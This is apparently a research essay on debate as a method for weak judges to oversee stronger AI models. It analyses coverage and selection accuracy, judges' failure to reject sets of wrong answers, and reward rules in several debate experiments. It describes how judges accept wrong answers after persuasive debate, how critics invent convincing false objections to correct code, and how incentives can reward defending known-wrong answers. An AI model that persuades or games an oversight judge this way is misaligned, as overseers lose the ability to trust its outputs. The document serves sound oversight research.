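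Coverage also depends on what counts as an answer. If the question were only whether a conjecture is true, a set containing "true" and "false" would always include the correct answer. But both debaters might lack a valid proof, leaving the judge to work out which answer is correct.

### Why a larger set can make the final answer worse

Because final accuracy is coverage times selection accuracy, a drop in selection accuracy can outweigh a gain in coverage. Suppose a small candidate set contains a correct answer for 70% of questions, and the procedure chooses correctly on 80% of those, for a final accuracy of 56%. If a larger set raises coverage to 80% but selection accuracy falls to 68%, final accuracy drops to about 54%. The larger set would need a selection accuracy of 70% to match the smaller one.

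A drop of that size is plausible for two reasons. First, the newly covered questions tend to be hard ones with only one or two correct candidates, so the procedure may choose correctly on, say, a fifth of them. That adds 2 percentage points to final accuracy. Second, the questions that the small set already covered now have more wrong candidates. If this lowers selection accuracy on them from 80% to 75%, final accuracy falls by 3.5 points.

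Brown and colleagues found a similar tension on MATH. When they increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tested choosing an answer by majority vote and with a reward model, which scores each solution. The accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing by coverage shows that its selection accuracy fell from about 49% to 42%, which offset nearly all of the gain in coverage. These methods involve no debate, so the results don't show whether debate would choose better.

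This calculation should use the coverage of the set the judge sees. If a system draws ten samples but debates only two, chosen at random, it has the coverage of two samples. The multiplication also assumes that the final answer is one of the candidates. A judge who can reject them all may return no answer, and a judge who can write a new answer may be right even when every candidate is wrong.

### Measuring coverage and selection separately

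Most studies of debate report only final accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether a method produced better candidates or chose better among them. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. In their system, two copies of a model answer a question independently, then each reads the other's latest response and updates its own, for up to five rounds. After each round, a moderator reads the question and the current responses, and either asks for another round or gives a final answer.

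The moderator is also a language model, which Hu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions. They rewarded it for following the output format, for giving a correct final answer, and for stopping the debate if at least one debater had the correct answer and continuing if neither did. They used the answer key only during training.

Hu and colleagues counted how many questions a debater had answered correctly by the time the moderator stopped the debate, and how many of those still ended with a wrong final answer. The table compares the untrained and trained moderators. The selection accuracies follow from the counts.

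| Test (questions) | Correct answer appeared | Final answer still wrong | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (500) | 385 → 351 | 77 → 15 | 80% → 96% |
| StrategyQA (500) | 386 → 369 | 42 → 9 | 89% → 98% |
| GSM8K (500) | 432 → 431 | 33 → 12 | 92% → 97% |
| MATH500 (500) | 180 → 187 | 25 → 8 | 86% → 96% |
| AMC (83) | 21 → 24 | 8 → 1 | 62% → 96% |

Selection improved on all five tests, while coverage rose slightly on two, hardly changed on GSM8K and fell on the other two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 34 fewer questions were covered with the trained moderator, but there were also 62 fewer mistakes on covered questions. The net gain of 28 correct answers raised final accuracy from 61.6% to 67.2%. The paper's conclusion claims that the method also makes a correct answer more likely to emerge, but the counts don't support this as a general claim.

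Hu and colleagues caution that the trained moderator usually stops earlier, so coverage may have fallen partly because the debaters had fewer rounds to find the correct answer. Stopping early can also reduce the count of selection errors, because a question counts as uncovered, not as a bad choice, if the moderator stops before a correct answer appears. On MMLU, this can't explain all of the improvement in selection. Even if the 34 lost questions counted as selection errors, the total would be 49, still well below 77.

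The counts also show that simple multiplication does not always give the right accuracy. On every test, the trained moderator's reported accuracy equals the number of covered questions minus the errors, so it gained nothing from answers of its own. The untrained moderator got 3 more questions right on AMC and 14 more on MATH500 than this subtraction gives. It may have written correct answers that neither debater gave, or the program that extracted the debaters' answers may have missed some.

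In these experiments the moderator was the same kind of model as the debaters, but debate as a form of oversight needs a judge weaker than the debaters. Hu and colleagues also paired 8-billion-parameter debaters with a 3-billion-parameter moderator. Training this moderator raised final accuracy from 61.4% to 65.6% on MMLU and from 60.6% to 71.2% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. On the two competition-mathematics tests, which have open-ended answers, training barely changed accuracy on MATH500 (27.8% to 28.0%) and reduced the number of correct answers on AMC by three out of 83.

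## What does the judge do when every candidate is wrong?

When no candidate is correct, each debate is between two wrong answers, and the best outcome is for the judge to reject every candidate. Whether the judge does so depends on which verdicts the rules allow and what the debaters gain from each.

### What each debater gains

Suppose the judge in the melting-ice example has to choose between "falls" and "rises". Each debater can attack the other answer while defending its own, defend its own without attacking, or admit that its own is wrong. Assume the judge picks the answer with less evidence against it, and tosses a coin if the two are tied. An objection from the opponent counts as evidence against an answer, and an admission by the answer's own debater counts as stronger evidence against it. The table gives the chance that the debater for "falls" wins.

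| Debater for "falls" | Opponent attacks | Opponent only defends | Opponent admits its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Only defends | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Admits its error | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Attacking is at least as good as the alternatives in every column, and the opponent faces the same choice, so both debaters attack. One shows that losing the bubble doesn't lower the level, and the other shows that the ice above the surface doesn't raise it. Both refutations are sound, and a careful judge could work out the correct answer from them. But the judge can't return that answer, so it picks one of the two false answers at random. A debater would lose by admitting that both answers are wrong, even though that would give the judge the most useful information.

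A judge that gives probabilities has a similar problem if the probabilities must add up to one, as in the QuALITY experiments. After two convincing refutations, it can only report 50% for each answer, which is also what it would report if it had understood nothing. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, each forced choice between two wrong answers rewards a false answer.

A judge that can reject both answers can return a correct verdict when both are wrong, but the debaters still have no reason to admit their errors. They may also lose their reason to attack each other's answers. If the judge rules on each answer separately, a debater's result depends only on its own answer, so it gains nothing by exposing the other's mistake. *When does debate help a weak judge?* gives this as the reason its research team abandoned dual-proposer debate, in which each of two models defends its own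 answer. For their later format, the team proposed a rule that penalizes both models if they agree and are both wrong, though someone still has to notice the error to apply it.

### An experiment with both-wrong rounds

In a February 2026 experiment, Elasky and Nakasako let the judge accept both solutions, one, or neither. GPT-5-mini wrote and defended the solutions, and the weaker GPT-5-nano judged them. In a second pair, Qwen3-8B debated and Qwen3-4B judged. The tasks came from BigCodeBench+, a repaired version of the BigCodeBench programming tasks, and from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid.

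The experiment compared seven formats. In dual-proposer debate, the judge saw two solutions and two rounds of speeches, with both debaters writing at the same time in each round. In proposer-critic debate, the judge saw one solution and an exchange between its author and a critic. In the two consultancy formats, the judge saw one or two solutions, and each model argued for its own solution without any interaction. In two more formats, the judge saw one or two solutions and no speeches. In the last format, the judge solved the task itself.

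On BigCodeBench+ with two GPT-5-mini solutions, the judge accepted 30% of incorrect answers as correct (its false positive rate) when it saw only the solutions, 39% under consultancy, and 90% under debate. The gap between consultancy and debate came mostly from rounds where both solutions were wrong. In those rounds, the judge was right 62% of the time under consultancy and 11% under debate. A judge forced to pick one solution would have scored zero there, so the option to reject both helped very little once the judge had read a debate.

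Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident models answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. If the false positive rate counts each solution separately, a judge that accepted exactly one solution in every both-wrong round would have a rate of 50% in those rounds. A rate of 90% suggests that the judge often made a slightly different mistake and accepted both. This fits the study's preliminary data, in which judges leaned towards "both correct" and showed no strong preference for either debater's position.

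"Both correct" was also a good default on these tasks. The two GPT-5-mini solutions were both correct in 82% of the BigCodeBench+ rounds, so a judge that always gave this verdict would be right that often, but wrong in every round where both solutions were wrong. On ARC-AGI, both solutions were correct in only 44% of rounds. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 67% on BigCodeBench+ and 6% on ARC-AGI.

The study also compared individual verdicts given after the speeches with those based on the solutions alone. Consultancy between two proposers changed 4.6% of verdicts, and debate changed 21%. Of the changes after debate, 76% made the verdict less accurate, so debate worsened about 16% of all verdicts and improved at most 5%.

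The other comparisons showed smaller differences, mostly in the same direction. Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, which varied the tasks, the model pair, the number of proposers and the method of choosing speeches. Debate did worse in 11, tied in four and did better in one. In the eight conditions with two proposers, debate was significantly less accurate in six and not significantly different in the other two.

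In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw only the solutions as when it also saw speeches. With solutions alone, it was significantly more accurate than with either form of debate on BigCodeBench+, and it matched the best format with speeches on ARC-AGI. Any improvement over a judge working alone therefore came from seeing a stronger model's solutions, and the arguments added nothing measurable.

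### Better speeches and harder questions

Elasky and Nakasako also tested whether better speeches would help. They had the debater write four versions of each speech, kept the highest-scoring one, and left the solutions unchanged. On ARC-AGI, this raised accuracy after debate by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points for the GPT-5 pair and by 0.4 to 6.8 for the Qwen pair. The effect on consultancy ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 0.4.

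Debate beat consultancy only in this test. On ARC-AGI with the GPT-5 pair, selecting speeches raised the accuracy of proposer-critic debate from 72.6% to 80.1% and lowered its false positive rate by 14.7 points, while consultancy's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On BigCodeBench+, selection helped consultancy slightly more than proposer-critic debate, by 1.9 points for the GPT-5 pair and 2.3 for the Qwen pair.

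Elasky and Nakasako see the ARC-AGI result as a sign that training debaters might help, though they call this speculative. The result gives little reason to expect an improvement in debates between two wrong answers, because all the statistically significant differences came from formats with one proposer. In the four comparisons with two proposers, selecting speeches didn't significantly favor either debate or consultancy.

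Proposer-critic debate also led consultancy on the hardest questions, which the models mostly failed, by 18.4 points in what the study calls answer accuracy, as distinct from the accuracy of the judge's verdicts. Elasky and Nakasako think the critic forced the proposer to deal with possible flaws. Consultancy still gave more accurate verdicts at every level of difficulty.

### How far the result can be trusted

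The 90% figure comes from one pair of small models on one set of programming tasks. Both solutions were correct in 82% of those rounds, so both were wrong in at most 18%, and the contrast between 11% and 62% is based on that minority. Nobody had trained the debaters or the judge for debate, and a judge trained to reject bad solutions might do much better.

Faulty tests may also account for part of the rise in false positives. If a test wrongly rejects a correct solution and the debate convinces the judge to accept it, the judge is right but the study records a false positive. The researchers had repaired the faulty tests they found but later abandoned BigCodeBench because of its labels. Most solutions were correct, so even a few bad labels could make up a noticeable share of the solutions marked wrong. I doubt bad labels explain a rise from 30% to 90%, but they make the exact size of the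 effect uncertain.

They also dropped ARC-AGI because their newer models solved nearly all of it. In the follow-up study by Elasky and colleagues, which used stronger models and replaced the second proposer with a critic, debate produced fewer false positives than consultancy on three of five model pairs. The February result is therefore evidence against a particular form of debate, in which two models defend their own answers before a weak judge and neither gains by refuting the other.

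### Tests that leave these questions out

Most debate experiments, including those by Kenton and colleagues and the pilots in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, can't reveal this weakness because their fixed pairs of answers always include the correct one. Some studies with generated answers use a filter that has the same effect.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a protocol in which the models can change their answers. Two models first answer each question independently, and the study keeps only the questions on which their answers differ and at least one is correct. Both protocols therefore always start with exactly one correct answer, so the study doesn't cover cases where both answers are wrong from the start. Under the new protocol, the models can still end up agreeing on the wrong answer, which Jiang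 and colleagues call an agreement trap.

For one of its two question sets, Arcadia Alignment kept only questions that its debating model had solved in some, but not all, of 50 attempts. For the other, it took questions that the model solved less than 60% of the time. That rule alone does not exclude questions the model never solved.

Filtering makes sense for measuring selection accuracy, but the resulting score doesn't measure how often the whole system would give a false answer. The less useful method can even score higher on a filtered test.

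For example, suppose that a system receives 100 questions and its candidate sets contain a correct answer for 60. Suppose that neither debate nor consultancy rejects any of those 60 sets, and that debate chooses correctly on 90% of them and consultancy on 85%. Suppose also that they reject the other 40 sets as often as they did in both-wrong rounds on BigCodeBench+, 11% of the time for debate and 62% for consultancy. Debate does better on a test limited to the 60 covered questions. On all 100, debate returns 54 correct answers and about 42 false ones, while consultancy returns 51 correct answers and about 24 false ones. Debate returns three more correct answers but about 17 more false ones, which makes it the worse choice if anyone is going to act on the answers.

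An experimenter could include rounds in which both answers are wrong without generating any answers, because each QuALITY question already has three wrong options. The experimenter could pair two of them in some rounds without telling the judge which rounds these are. The study could then report how often the judge rejected both answers, separately from its accuracy on the other rounds. Without such rounds, a judge that learns from the test may learn to accept one answer just because it has rejected the other, even when both are false.

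### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem for decades. In inference to the best explanation, people compare the available explanations of some evidence and conclude that the best one is true. Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot, because people can only compare explanations that somebody has thought of. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman et al., 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, says that the inference needs an additional premise.

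Dellsén gives an example in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*. Someone hears scratching and little footsteps in the wall and notices that some cheese has vanished. The only explanations they think of are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is very unlikely to be true, since a mouse is a much more likely explanation and is not among them.

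For a candidate set, the missing premise is about coverage, the share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct. Final accuracy can't exceed coverage, so even a perfect judge's choice is more likely right than wrong only if coverage is above 50%. This matches van Fraassen's point that one must already think the truth is probably in the set.

Unlike the scientists in these examples, an AI developer can measure coverage on questions with known answers. If coverage is 95%, the developer has good reason to trust candidate sets for similar questions, but only for similar ones, and people most want debate for questions where they have no answer key.

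Peter Lipton, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation, made two replies. One was that we can always compare a hypothesis with its negation. Either "the level falls" or "the level doesn't fall" must be true, so comparing them shows whether the hypothesis itself deserves belief. Dellsén answers that a negation usually explains nothing. "There was no break-in" doesn't explain a broken lock and missing valuables, so the break-in would be the better explanation by default, as would any other hypothesis that explained them.

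Lipton also tried to reach the same result indirectly. He argued that if a rival beats a hypothesis, then the hypothesis's negation beats it too, since the rival implies the negation. Dellsén points out that this argument counts only against the losing hypothesis, and the rival could still be the best of a bad lot. Likewise, when a debater refutes 48 in the clock example, the judge gains no reason to accept 24.

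Lipton's comparison with the negation works better for some sampled answers than for scientific theories. A critic can show that a program is wrong by finding one input on which it fails, without having a better program. But Dellsén's objection still applies to explanations of an odd measurement, since it is hard to judge how bad an explanation is without an alternative.

Lipton's other reply was that scientists can't rank theories reliably unless they have also been good at thinking of true ones. They use background theories to rank new ones, and if the background theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be too. Scientists chose those background theories in earlier comparisons, so for their rankings to be reliable now, the earlier candidates must have included true theories.

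According to Dellsén, this argument uses "reliable" in two senses. In the first, scientists are reliable if they rank theories correctly by the evidence, but they may still rank a false theory first because the evidence is misleading. Geologists had good evidence for fixed continents until the 1950s or 1960s, although continental drift was closer to the truth. In the second, scientists are reliable if they rank theories by how close they are to the truth, and we have no reason to grant that they can do this when their evidence is poor. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, also finds Lipton's replies unconvincing, but argues that van Fraassen's objection fails for another reason, which is that belief in an explanation isn't justified by comparing it with its rivals.

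Lipton's second reply is weak when applied to candidate sets. The judge and the generator are usually different models, so the judge's skill at comparing answers doesn't show that the generator can produce correct ones. Even if one model does both jobs, a generally reliable model may produce no correct answer to a particular question. The same misconception can also cause errors in both generation and judging. For example, a model that tends to answer 48 may also rate the argument for 48 highly.

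Jonah Schupbach replied in 2014 that a bad lot isn't the fault of the inference, since any form of reasoning can go wrong if it starts from bad material. On one reading that Dellsén considers, we should evaluate the inference on the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. Debate studies make the same assumption when they test only covered questions. This is a fair way to assess the judge, but knowing which step caused a false answer doesn't help the user who receives it.

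### Would the best answer stay the best?

In a more recent reply, *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) adds conditions to the inference. The first deals with people who haven't looked hard enough. For example, a man finds a mess in the kitchen and blames the roommate he is angry with, because he never thinks of the other one. Davey calls this an easy bad lot, and responds that the explanation must be the best of all those easily available, including any a calmer person would have thought of. Requiring a minimum number of hypotheses wouldn't be enough, since seven might come to mind before the one that matters. By the same reasoning, no fixed number of samples is enough. An easily available answer might be one the model gives when someone rewords the question, or one another model gives at once.

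Sometimes people shouldn't believe the best explanation even after looking carefully. In the 1820s and 1830s, physicists accepted that Fresnel's wave theory was the best available account of light, but it couldn't explain some results, and they withheld belief. Davey calls such cases hard bad lots. To exclude them, he also requires that we be justified in believing the explanation would remain the best if inquiry continued freely.

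Drawing more samples only partly tests this condition. In the clock example, two of the ten samples gave an answer that occurred only once (44 and 22). By the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next sample gives a new answer is therefore about 2 in 10, so it would be too early to stop. But when new answers stop appearing, this mostly shows that the model has already given its common answers. If it gives the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, another 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time. Inquiry in Davey's sense also brings in new evidence and ideas that nobody has had yet. Asking different models, running experiments or giving the model new tools would come closer to that than sampling the same model again.

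Davey thinks we can sometimes rule out rivals nobody has thought of. He draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. For instance, a detective may be able to rule out every suspect over six feet tall without examining each one. A computer's check of a formal proof is a severe test, because passing it is strong evidence for the proof whatever the other candidates are.

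Whether debate is a severe test depends on how often the judge approves wrong solutions. In the dual-proposer debates on BigCodeBench+, the judge rejected only 10% of wrong solutions, compared with 70% when it saw the solutions without any debate.

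## Can the judge be given a usable way to reject every candidate?

The judge in Elasky and Nakasako's experiment could reject both solutions, but when both were wrong, it was right only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Permission to reject is therefore not enough, because the judge must also notice when every candidate is wrong, without rejecting too many correct answers.

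### Adding "none of the above"

The simplest remedy is to give the judge an extra option, so in the ice example it would choose between "falls", "rises" and "none of the above". Most of the evidence on how models use this option comes from multiple-choice tests, in which nobody argues for the answers.

In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options and replaced the correct option with "none of the above". On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o chose "none of the above" 60% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 23%. Wang and colleagues suggested that models pick whichever option seems least incorrect, which a model can do well even if it rates several options as acceptable.

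*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on 28 models and found that accuracy dropped by 30–50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. The drop was much smaller in mathematics, probably because a model can work out the answer first and then see that it isn't listed. In subjects like business ethics, it has to compare the options, and one will always look best.

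Calculating first doesn't always help, though. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave models 300 school-level word problems with "something else" as the last option. When that was the correct choice, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the problems but chose it on only 17%. Two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, sometimes failed to find their result among the options and recalculated until it matched one. GPT-4o chose correctly on 98% of the problems, so this weakness depends heavily on the model.

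Newer models still have a milder form of this problem. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no listed option was valid. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 20.7% of the time. Not knowing the answer explains little of this, because the rates were almost as high (10.2% and 19.4%) on questions that the model had answered correctly in every run when the correct option was listed.

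On questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt only mentioned a penalty for wrong answers, and 9.1% when the prompt also said that there might be no valid option. A judge's instructions should therefore state this possibility outright. Even so, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time on a smaller set of questions from many subjects, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. The two sets differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that judges may find it harder to reject every candidate when a question can't be settled by calculation.

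The extra option can also lower accuracy when a correct answer is on the list. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), which tests models that read images, adding "none of the above" to the four original options lowered one model's accuracy on bird photographs from 61.4% to 55.7%.

Training can make a model reject more readily, but with a similar tradeoff. Tam and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of good and bad responses, including questions where "none of the above" was correct. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, but when "none of the above" was one of the wrong options, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, this training helps only when more than about 24% of candidate sets contain no correct answer. A developer therefore needs to estimate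 coverage before deciding how readily the judge should reject.

### A separate verdict on each answer

The judge can also rule each candidate correct or incorrect separately, which lets it reject the whole set without a special option. GPT-3.5 rarely chose "something else" in Song and colleagues' test, but it rejected a single wrong answer 97% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of separate verdicts, because the single wrong answers were random numbers, while the lists included near misses.

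A judge can also reject most wrong answers simply because it rejects most answers. On short logic problems, GPT-3.5 rejected 93% of wrong answers but accepted only 16% of right ones. Wang and colleagues found the opposite tendency in the larger Llama 3 model. On questions where it had always picked the correct option from the full list, it accepted 97% of correct options and 58% of incorrect ones when shown them one at a time.

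To know what an acceptance is worth, we need both rates and the share of candidates that are right. Call that share *p*, the share of right answers the judge accepts *t*, and its false positive rate *f*. The share of accepted answers that are correct, known as precision, is then

precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 candidates are right, it accepts 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 92% of its acceptances are correct. If only 20 are right, it accepts 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so only 43% are correct. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second it sees far more wrong answers. To reach 90% precision there while still accepting 90% of right answers, it would have to accept only 2.5% of wrong ones.

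This matters because people want to use debate on hard questions, where most candidates are likely to be wrong. A judge can look trustworthy when tested on easy questions and then mostly accept errors on harder ones.

Separate verdicts also make it harder to reject a whole set of wrong answers, because the judge has to reject each one. If the clock set contained only the wrong answers 48, 24 and 22, a judge that ruled on each independently with a 30% false positive rate would reject all three just 34% of the time. The judge may also accept two incompatible answers, and then the system needs another rule for choosing between them.

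### One answer, one critic

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a judge give better verdicts on individual solutions. In their proposer-critic debates, the critic declared whether it agreed with the proposer's solution, and neither side could change its position during the debate. Both gave two rounds of speeches before the judge ruled. They compared this format with open consultancy, which has no critic.

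The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. In each of five pairs of models, the debating model solved more of the tasks on its own than the judge did.

Elasky and colleagues scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" so that a judge can't score well by accepting everything. Each F1 score combines the share of a class that the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it names that class. The table shows how debate changed the results compared with consultancy.

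| Debater / judge | Tasks | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Rounds in which the judge accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
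| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, reducing false positives by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points while the judge rejected hardly any more correct solutions. Those figures are based on all rounds, including those with a correct solution. Among wrong solutions only, the share the judge accepted fell from roughly 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pair, from 49% to 22% for Gemini, and from 70% to 47% for Opus.

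These improvements are large, but the judge is still about as fallible as the one in the example. After debate, the larger Qwen pair's judge accepted about 95% of right solutions and 33% of wrong ones. In the experiment, 74% of all solutions were right, as were 89% of those the judge accepted. If the same rates held on questions where only 20% of solutions were right, 42% of the solutions it accepted would be right after debate and 28% after consultancy. The rates would probably get worse, since errors on hard questions tend to be harder to spot.

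The critic helped the judge on one programming problem, which was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or to report that this is impossible. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the problem's examples and one trivial case, and accepted it. In the debate, the critic argued for the higher minimum, and the judge rederived it, constructed an input that neither debater had tried, and rejected the program.

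### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues concluded that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and that the judge must check the critic's claims. In all five pairs, the debating model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

In the three pairs that improved, the judge did its own checking in 78–100% of the correct verdicts that the study reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of such verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In one case that the gpt-oss judge got wrong, the critic had named an input on which the program failed. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for this input, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

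The first condition has better support than the second. A single model, Claude Opus, classified the judges' behaviour, and nobody checked its labels against human ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the same team's later account, suggests that even the larger Qwen judge was mostly rubber-stamping. That judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that gap is probably because critics make mistakes on harder questions, but a judge that tested each claim should still resist a mistaken critic more often than this.

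The benefit also shrinks as the judge gets stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with the same model that debated, the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better than the original without a critic. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt cut the gain to 7.3 points for the same reason.

The later account adds mathematics and reports that the gpt-oss pair did better there with debate than with consultancy, although it had gained nothing on programming. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well in mathematics when it saw only the solution (a macro-F1 of 0.750, against 0.746 after debate), so debate had only avoided the harm done by the consultant's speeches. The larger Qwen judge did better after debate (0.690) than when it saw only the solution (0.641).

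Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three pairs that improved on code and puzzles, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. Leaving out the rebuttals cut the cost for the larger Qwen pair from about 6 cents per problem to 2. Adding a second consultant did not help the way adding a critic did. It made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller Qwen pair's verdicts worse.

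If one critique accounts for all of the benefit, the method may no longer be debate. A commenter on the later account said that it sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than an adversarial debate, and the team agreed that its format isn't adversarial. The label matters little for rejecting bad candidates, but the result doesn't show whether two opponents who are each trying to win would serve the judge as well.

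### What to reward

Elasky and colleagues told their critics that they could win by agreeing with a correct solution and would lose by objecting to one that the judge accepted. The study involved no training, so these rewards existed only in the prompt. The exact form of the rewards would matter a great deal in training.

A critic that earns one point whenever the judge rejects an answer, and nothing otherwise, should object to every answer. This includes answers it believes are right, because an objection might work and carries no penalty. Suppose its invented objections lower the judge's acceptance of right answers from 90% to 60%, and of wrong answers from 30% to 20%. Both rates fall by a third, so precision stays at 43% when one answer in five is right. The judge looks stricter because it rejects more answers, but it now accepts a third fewer correct answers, and the answers it accepts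 are no more likely to be right.

Invented objections can be convincing, especially about code. One critic in the May 2026 study traced a correct program but left out a line that updated a counter, and concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Critics objected to correct solutions in 3.0–10.7% of programming rounds, compared with 0.8–1.7% of rounds on the puzzles, where a false claim is easier to check against the examples. They did this without any reward for rejection. (How reinforcement learning changes critics is a separate matter.)

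A fairer rule gives the critic a point for a correct stance and takes one away for an incorrect stance, so the critic should object only if it thinks the answer is more likely wrong than right. The team's own rule favors rejection more. It penalizes both models for agreeing on a wrong answer and gives them nothing for agreeing on a right one. When they disagree, it rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. If every reward and penalty is one point, a critic that gives the answer a probability *q* of being right expects 1 − 2*q* from objecting and *q* − 1 from agreeing. Objecting is better whenever *q* is below two thirds, so the critic should object even to some answers it thinks are probably right. A larger penalty for mistaken objections would correct this.

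A debater assigned to one of the candidates needs a different incentive, since admitting that all of them are wrong normally means losing. Suppose it earns one point if the judge accepts its answer, and the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers. Defending an answer it knows is wrong then earns 0.3 points on average, so a confirmed statement that every candidate is wrong has to earn more than that. The required reward rises as the judge accepts more wrong answers. If the judge accepts 90% of them, as in the February experiment, the statement has to earn more than 0.9 points.

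The reward also needs to penalize debaters for saying that all candidates are wrong when one is right. Otherwise, two debaters with weak answers could both give up and collect the reward. During training, an answer key can show whether the statement was true. Without a key, the judge has to decide whether it was true, and the debaters are again rewarded for persuading the judge.

### A confidence threshold

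Another remedy is to accept an answer only if the judge is sufficiently confident in it. If a right answer earns one point and a false one loses *c* points, accepting makes sense when the probability of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). For example, if *c* is 4, the threshold is 80%.

A higher threshold rejects some right answers along with the wrong ones, so a threshold that suits hard questions rejects many right answers on easy ones. Suppose raising the threshold cuts the share of right answers the judge accepts from 90% to 60%, and the share of wrong ones from 30% to 5%. On a hard question, where 20 of 100 candidates are right, the judge then accepts 12 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and precision rises from 43% to 75%. On an easy question, where 80 are right, the same change removes 5 wrong answers but also 24 right ones.

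A confidence threshold also helps only if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Wang and colleagues measured the probability models gave the word "yes" when they accepted an option as correct. For the larger Llama 3 model on general knowledge, this averaged 23.6% for correct options and 20.3% for the most convincing incorrect ones. Any threshold that removed most of the errors would have removed most of the right answers too. These models are old, but the more recent gpt-oss judge had the same problem, with a confidence of 0.99 in a false verdict.

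Telling the judge the penalty for a mistake doesn't guarantee that it will apply the right threshold. In Kim and Jung's tests, a correct choice earned 4 points and a wrong one normally lost 1, so a model should have guessed only if it gave an option more than a 20% chance of being right. A half-point penalty would lower that threshold to 11%, and a two-point penalty would raise it to 33%. But changing the penalty within this range barely changed how often models chose invalid options. GPT-5-mini chose them on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. A developer would do better to set the threshold outside the model, using questions with known answers.

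*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that trying to measure confidence better by taking the majority verdict over several judge calls can backfire when some wrong answers fool the judge on most calls. Suppose each call accepts a right answer 90% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 40% are deceptive and fool the judge on 70% of calls, while the rest fool it on about 3%. A single call therefore has an average false positive rate of about 30%. With enough calls, the majority accepts every right answer, but also every deceptive one, so the false positive rate rises to 40%. If one answer in five is right, precision falls from 43% to 38%.

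Extra calls lower precision if they raise false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar found that this happened with model judges on a set of competition mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Going back for more answers

If the judge rejects every candidate, the system can generate new ones and try again. This could repair low coverage, but it also gives the judge more chances to accept a false answer.

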